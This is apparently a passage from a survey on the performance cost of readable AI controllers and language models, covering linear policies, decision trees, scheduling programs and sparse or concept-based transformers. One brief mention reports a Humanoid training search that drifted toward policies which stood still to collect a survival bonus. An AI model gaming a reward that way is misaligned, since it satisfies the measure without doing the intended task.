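Kautz and Selman tried this on 40 random sets of clauses with between 75 and 200 variables, generated to be especially hard. With 200 variables, the two approximations were enough to answer 83 percent of questions that fixed two variables. Answering 1,000 such questions took 55 seconds on average using the approximations first and a general solver for the rest, compared with 12,962 seconds (about three and a half hours) using the solver alone. Preparing the approximations took about an hour and five minutes, so the method saved time even within the first 1,000 questions. The result surprised Kautz and Selman because random clauses have no obvious structure to exploit.

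These questions each concern a single decision. An engineer may also want to know whether a policy will ever lead to an accident, and the answer depends on the environment too. Even "always wait" can be hard to check for this. A factored environment can contain the memory of a computer that runs a program while the agent waits, and deciding whether that program ever sets a certain bit is PSPACE-complete. Restricting the form of the policy can't make this easy, because "always wait" is already as simple as a policy can be. The engineer would need a simpler model of the environment that still covers everything that could cause an accident.

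## Measured results on small and readable controllers

A readable controller may earn less reward than a neural network because no policy of that form and size does better. Or the training method may have missed a better one, which is a serious possibility for trees because finding the best tree is NP-hard. The inputs may also be unsuitable, as when a tree has to test single pixels instead of the position of a ball. Only the first explanation is a limit of the kind the theorems establish, and most experiments can't show which explanation is correct.

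### Linear policies for simulated robots

In the MuJoCo simulator's locomotion tasks, a robot earns most of its reward by moving forward. Researchers usually train neural networks for these tasks, but Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used linear policies, in which the force on each joint is a weighted sum of the state variables. A linear policy for HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 state variables and 6 joints, needs only 102 weights. Rajeswaran and colleagues had already shown that linear policies can compete with neural networks on these tasks, and Mania and colleagues looked for a simpler way to train them.

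The method changes all the weights slightly in a random direction, runs the robot once with the change and once with its opposite, and moves the weights towards the better of the two. The table compares it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that trains neural networks, after the same number of simulated steps.

| Task | Linear policy | SAC network | Best linear policy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
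| Hopper | 3,306 | about 3,000 | 3,909 |
| Walker2d | 4,205 | about 3,500 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 2,072 | about 2,500 | 5,146 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,024 | about 11,500 | 6,722 |

So the network was already far ahead on HalfCheetah in 2018. Nobody knows the highest possible return on these tasks, so the good results don't prove that the interpretability tax is zero. The bad result doesn't prove that 102 weights can't do better either, because the search often fails. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70 percent of the time on most tasks but only 20 percent on Walker2d. A researcher who tried Walker2d twice would have a 64 percent chance of failing both times, and might wrongly conclude that linear policies can't solve the task.

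A linear policy earned 11,600 on the Humanoid task, more than any result Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. But the robot can earn nearly 5,000 by standing still, because the task gives a bonus for not falling over. Mania and colleagues had to remove this bonus during training because it led the search to policies that never moved.

### Atari games with a few neurons

A network that plays Atari games from the screen has to recognise objects as well as choose moves. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) separates the two jobs. An encoder stores fragments of images and identifies which of them appear on the screen. A network of 6 to 18 neurons, one for each joystick action, then chooses the move. This network has no hidden layers and at most about 3,000 connections, while the networks the paper compares it with have at least 436,000.

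The tiny network had the best score in two of ten games, Phoenix and Fishing Derby, and came close in Qbert. In Seaquest it scored 320, while the best of the others scored 1,390. The controllers it was compared with all came from evolutionary methods, and other methods had already beaten human scores in most Atari games.

The reason for the tiny network's poor results on some games is unclear. Cuccu and colleagues stopped every game after 1,000 frames to save computing time, although longer games usually bring higher scores. They suspect that the encoder had trouble with the many small moving objects in Kangaroo and Name This Game, and that Demon Attack and Seaquest have dynamics too complex for such a small network to learn easily.

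The encoder isn't small, either. A typical run ended with 30 to 50 stored fragments, each an image of 70 × 80 pixels, for a total of 168,000 to 280,000 numbers. If we count the feature definitions as part of the policy, much of the saving disappears. Cuccu and colleagues argue that the encoder is too simple to make any of the decisions. If they're right, their result shows that choosing a move can be easy once something else has described the screen well.

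### Trees copied from networks

Many later studies avoid the problem of vision by giving the controller the positions of objects. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) did this for the table-tennis game Pong. Its algorithm, VIPER, starts with a trained network and records which action it takes in each state. It fits a decision tree to these examples, runs the tree in the game, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and fits a new tree to all the examples. It gives more weight to states where a mistake would do more harm. In Pong, the paddle's position matters much more just before the ball arrives than while it is flying away.

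The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played Pong perfectly. Trees of this size are hard for people to read, but a computer can check them. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses a simpler game in which the ball bounces off a wall. Their claim was that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always bounces back up within 40 steps. They could write this as linear inequalities because both the tree and the ball's motion follow linear rules within each region of the state space. The check at first found a starting position from which the tree lost, but the proof succeeded after they made the paddle slightly longer.

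Copying an opaque policy into a readable one has remained popular. Saulières counts 34 works that do this, and half of them use trees. VIPER succeeded with trees of hundreds of nodes, but that success doesn't extend to trees small enough to follow by hand.

### The best possible small trees

To measure how much performance a policy loses when it is limited to a small tree, researchers need the best tree of that size. Vos and Verwer find it by solving a single large optimisation problem. Its unknowns include how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These frequencies must be consistent with the environment, since the agent can leave a state only as often as it enters it or starts there. Other unknowns, each yes or no, specify which feature and threshold each node tests and which action each leaf takes. In each state, the frequency of every action the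 tree doesn't choose must be zero.

A solver then searches for the tree with the highest return, while keeping an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal when its return is within 0.01 percent of that bound. They tested this method on trees with at most eight leaves in 13 environments, with a time limit of two hours. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1.

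| Environment | States | Tree copied by VIPER | Tree from the solver | Proved the best of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
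| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

The solver finished its proof in seven of the 13 environments. In five of these, the best small tree loses nothing, to two decimal places. In the other two, which are the smaller versions of Frozen Lake, where an agent slips on ice and has to avoid holes, it loses 0.04 and 0.05. Better training cannot reduce these losses unless the tree gets more leaves or different features.

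The copied trees alone would have given a very different impression of how well small trees can perform. In the XOR environment, the right action depends on two features together, and testing either one alone is nearly useless. VIPER grows its tree one test at a time, so it has no good way to choose the first. In the largest Frozen Lake, VIPER used leaves on the right side of the grid, which the optimal policy often crosses but the small tree never reaches, and had too few left to avoid the holes on the left.

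A tree that reproduces the optimal policy in every state can also be needlessly large. In the navigation task, such a tree has 68 decision nodes, while the solver's tree performs equally well with seven.

Where the solver ran out of time, its result gives only an upper bound on the tax. In noughts and crosses, its tree scores 0.43, but VIPER's tree of the same size scores 0.80, so the tax is at most 0.20. Some loss would not be surprising, because a tree with eight leaves can never use all nine squares.

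Xiong and colleagues applied SPOT to larger environments. It alternates between evaluating the current tree and searching for a better one. In a model of a wireless network with 6,825 states, its eight-leaf tree scored 0.997 after an hour. A low score can mean only that the search missed a better tree, as happened with another communication protocol, firewire. Vos and Verwer's solver reached only 0.05 in an hour, and SPOT scored slightly below zero from a random start. SPOT reached 0.64 when it started from a tree that Vos and Verwer's solver had found in five minutes.

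SPOT doesn't prove that its final tree is the best of its size. Xiong and colleagues guarantee convergence to the optimum only when some tree of the allowed size is an optimal policy, so that limiting the size doesn't reduce performance. They may also use a different scoring scale from Vos and Verwer, since all the trees they report for noughts and crosses score about −1.

One of SPOT's trees controls a tiger that hunts a randomly moving antelope on a 5 × 5 grid. The tree covers 625 states with eight leaves and scores 0.84. In the open, the tiger moves up if it is in the lower part of the grid and down otherwise. If the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is far to the right, the tiger first closes the horizontal gap.

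### Return at different sizes

A single tree gives one point on the curve of return against size. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) recorded many points by removing branches step by step. They extracted their trees, which had up to 1,024 leaves, using a method from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That paper reports programs that match the networks they copy.

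Most of Ringer and Tokic's trees came close to their networks too. On the original Lunar Lander task, where a spacecraft must land gently, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. But on HalfCheetah the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. Mania and colleagues' best linear policy scored 6,722 with only 102 weights, though on an older version of the task. A tree can use only as many combinations of forces as it has leaves, whereas a linear policy varies the forces smoothly, so the tree's poor result may be due more to its form than its size.

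The most effective pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones and runs the policy again. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, it produced these trees:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
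| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The return falls and then rises again as the tree shrinks. The tax can't explain this, because it never rises when more leaves are allowed. Either pruning produced some bad trees at intermediate sizes, or chance affected the averages, which have a reported spread of 91 to 164 points. In any case, the 32-leaf tree shows that most of the original tree's leaves were unnecessary.

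Ringer and Tokic say each edit must pass a non-inferiority test. In medicine, this is a statistical test of whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Their version only compares the average return with a threshold, usually the previous tree's return minus a fixed allowance. If the allowance is 5 percent of the original return, ten edits can together lose half of that return, unless it reaches a fixed minimum first.

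Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of policy forms in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained about 40,000 smaller policies to imitate trained networks, including linear policies, trees with 4 to 128 nodes, trees that test weighted sums, and very small neural networks. The smaller policies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but did worse on average on the MuJoCo and Atari tasks.

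No form of policy was best on every task. The best combination of simplicity and return came from a small network on Lunar Lander and from a tree on Pong. The most complex policies failed to solve Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting a policy's size can help it generalise.

None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 18 actions and a state of 180 numbers describing the objects on the screen. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that readable policies are hard to compute when the state has many variables. But they made only about 400 policies for all four Atari games, all by copying, the method that failed on XOR, so a good small policy for Seaquest may still exist.

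### Short programs for scheduling

Factories already use readable policies to schedule work. In job-shop scheduling, each job is a series of operations that must run in order on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. A common approach is to follow a simple rule whenever a machine becomes free, such as "take the shortest operation first". In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) learned programs that switch between five such rules. The programs have at most four levels of if-else conditions. Each condition compares zero with a weighted sum of five measurements, such as the share of machines that are available.

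The table shows how much longer the schedules take than the best ones known. Each size gives the number of jobs and machines.

| Method | 15 × 15 | 30 × 20 | 50 × 15 | 100 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rule for each problem | 17.7% | 23.4% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
| Network that switches between the rules | 17.0% | 20.8% | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| Program that switches between the rules | 9.1% | 14.9% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
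| Best of four other neural methods | 6.5% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| General-purpose solver, one hour | 0.02% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

The program clearly beats the network that chooses between the same rules. The gap probably comes from how the network was trained, since a large enough network could imitate the program closely. The network is rewarded only at the end of a schedule, which makes it hard to learn which choices were good. Hu and colleagues instead test whole programs and keep those that produce the shortest schedules. With 100 trial schedules per problem, their programs already beat the network, which had 10,000.

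But each program was trained on a single problem, so it had to produce only one good schedule, and the results don't show how well it would handle other jobs. The training is in effect a search for a schedule, and it takes about 22 minutes per problem. The programs' remaining disadvantage on smaller problems could come from program size, from the training, or from the five rules, which may be unable to produce the best schedule in any combination.

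Hu and colleagues also prove that the loss shrinks exponentially as the program gets deeper. The proof assumes that the value of a state changes gradually with the measurements, and that every condition shrinks the region of states it applies to by a fixed factor. With five measurements, halving one measurement's range reduces the region's diameter by only about 8 percent, so the proof guarantees little reduction in loss for a program four levels deep.

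Google uses an even shorter rule in its data centres. Its scheduling system has to choose a machine for each new job, and it wastes capacity if a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and automatic tests select the best versions, found a rule that fits in a few lines. If a job would take a share x of a machine's free processing power and a share y of its free memory, the rule prefers the machine with the lowest value of

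x + y + x/y + y/x.

A job that takes half of each resource gives a value of 3, while one that takes 20 percent of one and 80 percent of the other gives 5.25. The rule therefore favours machines where the job uses similar proportions of both.

In its 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company preferred the rule to a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand and debug. As with the job-shop programs, these results don't show how far the rule is from the best possible policy.

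### Measuring readability

Most of these studies measure readability by counting leaves, levels or neurons. To compare policies of different forms, Kohler and colleagues rewrite each one as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. They use the program's running time per action as a proxy for the work of calculating an action by hand, and its length in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy.

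The two measurements can rank policies differently. A large tree has a long program but is quick to apply, because each decision follows a single path. A small network can have a shorter program, but every decision uses all of it. Kohler and colleagues also found that the time a computer needed to prove facts about the small networks' actions grew exponentially with the networks' size.

Running time is a poor substitute for human effort in some cases, since a processor can multiply two decimals about as easily as compare them. Kohler and colleagues give an example of a linear policy for Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. If p is the car's position and v its velocity, the policy calculates three scores:

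- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

It then takes the action with the highest score. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. If the velocity is −0.02, it pushes left. The policy is roughly "push in the direction the car is already moving". This summary is much easier to understand than the six multiplications, but measuring the program's running time or length would not show that it exists.

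Kohler and colleagues validate their measurements by comparing them with earlier user studies, which found that people understand decision trees more easily than models based on equations. But some of those studies used models that make predictions, such as the function of a protein, and a controller's user also has to understand how its actions add up over time. Hu and colleagues had a language model explain one of their programs, but this doesn't show that a factory worker would understand the explanation. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one, and call for user studies. Neither they nor Kohler, Hu, Xiong, or Vos and Verwer tested whether people could predict what a policy would do or find a mistake in it.

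## Readable large neural networks

The most capable AI systems are neural networks with billions of parameters, trained on text from many fields. Nobody has built a readable controller with comparable abilities, so we can't measure the interpretability tax as Vos and Verwer did for small trees. Researchers have instead measured how much these networks can store, and how much more compute it takes to train networks whose parts people can understand.

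### The size that knowledge requires

A language model is a policy that maps the text so far to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If users ask it for facts that don't follow from anything else, it has to store them to answer correctly, and the counting argument for answer keys applies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. If about 500 different years are plausible, the answer takes about 9 bits to store, and better reasoning can't reduce that.

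Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits a network can store by training networks on biographies of imaginary people with random attributes. Networks of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random strings of tokens, so the networks had nothing to learn except the strings themselves. They calculated how many bits the trained network saved in describing the strings, and enlarged the data until this saving stopped growing. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. But the figure depends on the set-up, and a similar experiment with random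 labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.78 bits per parameter.

These figures give a minimum size. Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary people has a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a major (100), an employer (263) and a pronoun (2). Adding the base-2 logarithms of these numbers gives about 47.6 bits per person. For 100 million people, that makes 600 million facts and 4.76 billion bits, not counting the names.

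| Bits stored per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 16, the most a 16-bit parameter can hold | 0.3 billion |
| 3.6, as for random strings | 1.3 billion |
| 2, as for facts met 1,000 times | 2.4 billion |
| 1, as for facts met 100 times | 4.8 billion |

Only the first row is a true lower bound, because it follows from counting alone. The other rows assume that no training method stores facts more compactly than the methods these researchers used.

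A plain table of the same facts takes about 600 megabytes but, like a phone book, is still readable. Developers can also keep the table outside the network and let the network search it.

The number of parameters needed to store facts doesn't seem to be falling. Li tested models with known parameter counts on obscure factual questions. Larger models answered more of them, but across 100 models with known release dates, newer models showed no measurable advantage over older ones of the same size. General ability per parameter, by contrast, doubles about every 3.5 months, according to an estimate Li cites. Li concludes that better training can compress skills such as reasoning, but not facts. Skills are also harder to read in a network than facts, since a stored date needs no explanation.

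### Neurons with several meanings

People struggle to read a network's skills partly because many neurons don't correspond to a single concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere.

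There is room for a great many such patterns. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, construct d² directions in a space of d dimensions so that the overlap between any two, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is at most

2/√d + 1/d.

With 2,048 dimensions, this gives more than four million directions with overlaps below 0.05. Mack and colleagues also cite bounds by Adler and Shavit, which suggest that a layer can compute with roughly d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Giving each of these features its own neuron would require about 2,000 times as many neurons, so a network without superposition could be much larger.

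Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition by changing the function that determines each neuron's output. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) favours the largest values in a layer. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, so a feature in one neuron survives better than one spread over several. The resulting networks performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra step that rescales the layer's output restored the lost performance.

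Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which kind of network it came from, and judged whether one rule explained most of its strongest responses. In networks of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of passing neurons from about 35 to 60 percent. In the largest network, which had 50 billion parameters, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without it.

This gain in readability seemed to have no drawback, but Elhage and colleagues found evidence that the rescaling step restores some of the weak, spread-out patterns, which may then be even harder to read. They also later lost confidence in their test, because a neuron can have one meaning when it responds strongly and several when it responds weakly.

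### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons instead (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained transformers to predict Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest networks kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections.

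To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In others, it has to close the right number of brackets or track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (here, a set of neurons and channels) that could do the task on its own with a loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86 percent. They froze everything else at its average activation over the training data. They measured readability by the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard in general, so the search may return one that is larger than necessary. When they disabled each circuit and left the rest of the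 network intact, the network did the task badly.

The circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense network that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the place where the string ends.

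The circuit for brackets averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would make mistakes when a very long list diluted the average or an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raised it. Both kinds of input fooled the sparse network, and long lists also fooled dense networks of similar ability. In this case, they could predict how the whole network would fail on inputs unlike those in the task by reading a small part of it.

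Gao and colleagues plotted circuit size against loss on code prediction for many networks. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. In a wider network, the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways, and each neuron has fewer of them. So we can't tell from the trade-off at one network size what a larger network could achieve. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

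Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense networks of similar ability. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Hardware is part of the reason. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that process dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Training also left many neurons inactive. Gao and colleagues see much room for improvement, but doubt that sparse networks will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

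Small circuits can also be misleading. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect the network's real computations. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing neurons at their averages is a weaker test than giving them other values that occur in normal use. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), however, further supports weight sparsity. It reports explanations for a substantial fraction of single nonzero weights, far more than in dense networks.

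### Cheaper designs

Mack and colleagues designed the ParityTransformer to be readable with smaller tradeoffs. A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Before each feed-forward layer, the ParityTransformer must express its internal state as a combination of a few features from a large fixed dictionary, made of the nearly perpendicular directions described above. The feed-forward layer receives only these features, so it can't use hidden ones. The network calculates each direction from parities of the bits in the feature's number, so it doesn't need to store an enormous table.

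The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens of training to reach about the same loss as a dense network trained on 3 billion. It also took longer per token, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training used 8 to 14 times as much compute in total. They compared its features with those extracted from dense networks by sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features after training. Changing an answer took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's features, but short descriptions fit those features less well in an automated test.

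In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add a single readable layer just before the network's output. This layer represents the network's state as a sum of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, three times as many unlabelled ones, and a remainder. Each term adds a definite amount to the score of every possible next token, so a reader can see which concepts raised a token's score. Their model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

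They also trained smaller networks with and without the concept layer and concluded that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance grows with computation. In their fits, the loss of the readable networks falls slightly faster as computation increases. They attribute this to the smallest networks, where the concept layer contains most of the parameters, so the trend may not continue in larger networks.

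Steerling-8B requires fewer resources partly because much less of it is readable. The transformer below its concept layer remains opaque. A reader might learn that a concept such as "contract law" made a word more likely, but not how the network detected that concept. Concepts account for about 88 percent of the output, measured by the size of their contributions, but this includes unlabelled concepts.

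| Design | Parameters | What people can read | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | up to tens of millions, not counting zeros | small circuits, down to single connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion | features entering each feed-forward layer | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion | concepts just before the output | within about 10 percent of models with more training |
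| Dual-Stream Transformer | 29 million | attention heads with limited or no mixing | 2.5 to 8 percent higher loss |

The last row comes from *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026). The loss was 8 percent higher when the attention heads worked independently and 2.5 percent higher when they could exchange limited information. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with a set of learned vectors, some of which came to represent concepts people can name, such as "woman".

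*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, notes that networks designed to be readable usually do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. A newer design in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps only the most active neurons in each feed-forward layer. Most of the network's neurons seem to have a single meaning, and the paper's measurements suggest that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity.

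### The dispute over unreadable networks

The best evidence for the view that any system as capable as a large language model must be unreadable is superposition, in which networks benefit from mixing features together, and the large penalty for preventing it. SoLU's smaller benefit in the largest network also fits this view. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", but their experiments don't show this, and the circuits they analysed were simple.

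Another view is that large networks may already be about as readable as any system with their abilities could be. A handwritten program that answered the same range of questions would also need an enormous store of facts and many rules. Even the decision trees for chess endgames were too complex for chess experts to understand. Ordinary networks may also be easier to read than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits using the neurons of ordinary language models directly, and found that neurons describe the computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. This view has no comparison to support it, because no equally capable system of another kind exists.

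A more optimistic view is that researchers could turn networks into ordinary, readable programs that behave the same way. Every network is already a program in the trivial sense that it multiplies and adds a long list of numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables.

The circuits for quotation marks and brackets are the best evidence for this view, since a programmer could rewrite each of them in a few lines. Gao and colleagues also took a first step towards translating existing networks. They trained a sparse network to match an already trained dense one, and trained extra layers to convert activations between the two. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse network and applied the converted change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to choose the other quotation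 mark.

But a researcher needed about a day to interpret each circuit, even after the automatic search. In a comment on leogao's 2025 forum post about the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could handle larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and suggest that people may need automated help to understand them. So even if every line of a translation were correct, the whole program could be too long for anyone to read.

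### Why a measured cost is not a lower bound

Gao and colleagues train a readable network with 1,000 times the usual computation, which shows that this much is enough for a network of that ability. Showing that it is necessary would require a proof that no network of that ability can meet the same standard of readability with less. The interpretability tax excludes the computation used to find a policy, so it doesn't include this extra training. If a readable network eventually matches a dense one, its tax relative to that dense network is zero, however much computation the training took.

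The measured disadvantage of sparse networks depends on the training method and the hardware. Gao and colleagues found that lowering the number of weights gradually works better than imposing the limit from the start. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. A chip designed for scattered connections would reduce the disadvantage, although Gao and colleagues argue that it couldn't remove it.

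The definition of "readable" matters at least as much. Mack and colleagues' network requires far fewer resources than a weight-sparse one, but it isn't transparent in the same way. Their method reveals the features that enter a layer, while the weights that process those features can remain dense. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues that conclusions about circuits depend on the method of analysis, even for a single network.

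Measurements on small networks can also understate how hard it is to make large ones readable. Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU increased the share of readable neurons by about 25 percentage points in networks of up to 40 layers, but by 9 points at 64 layers.
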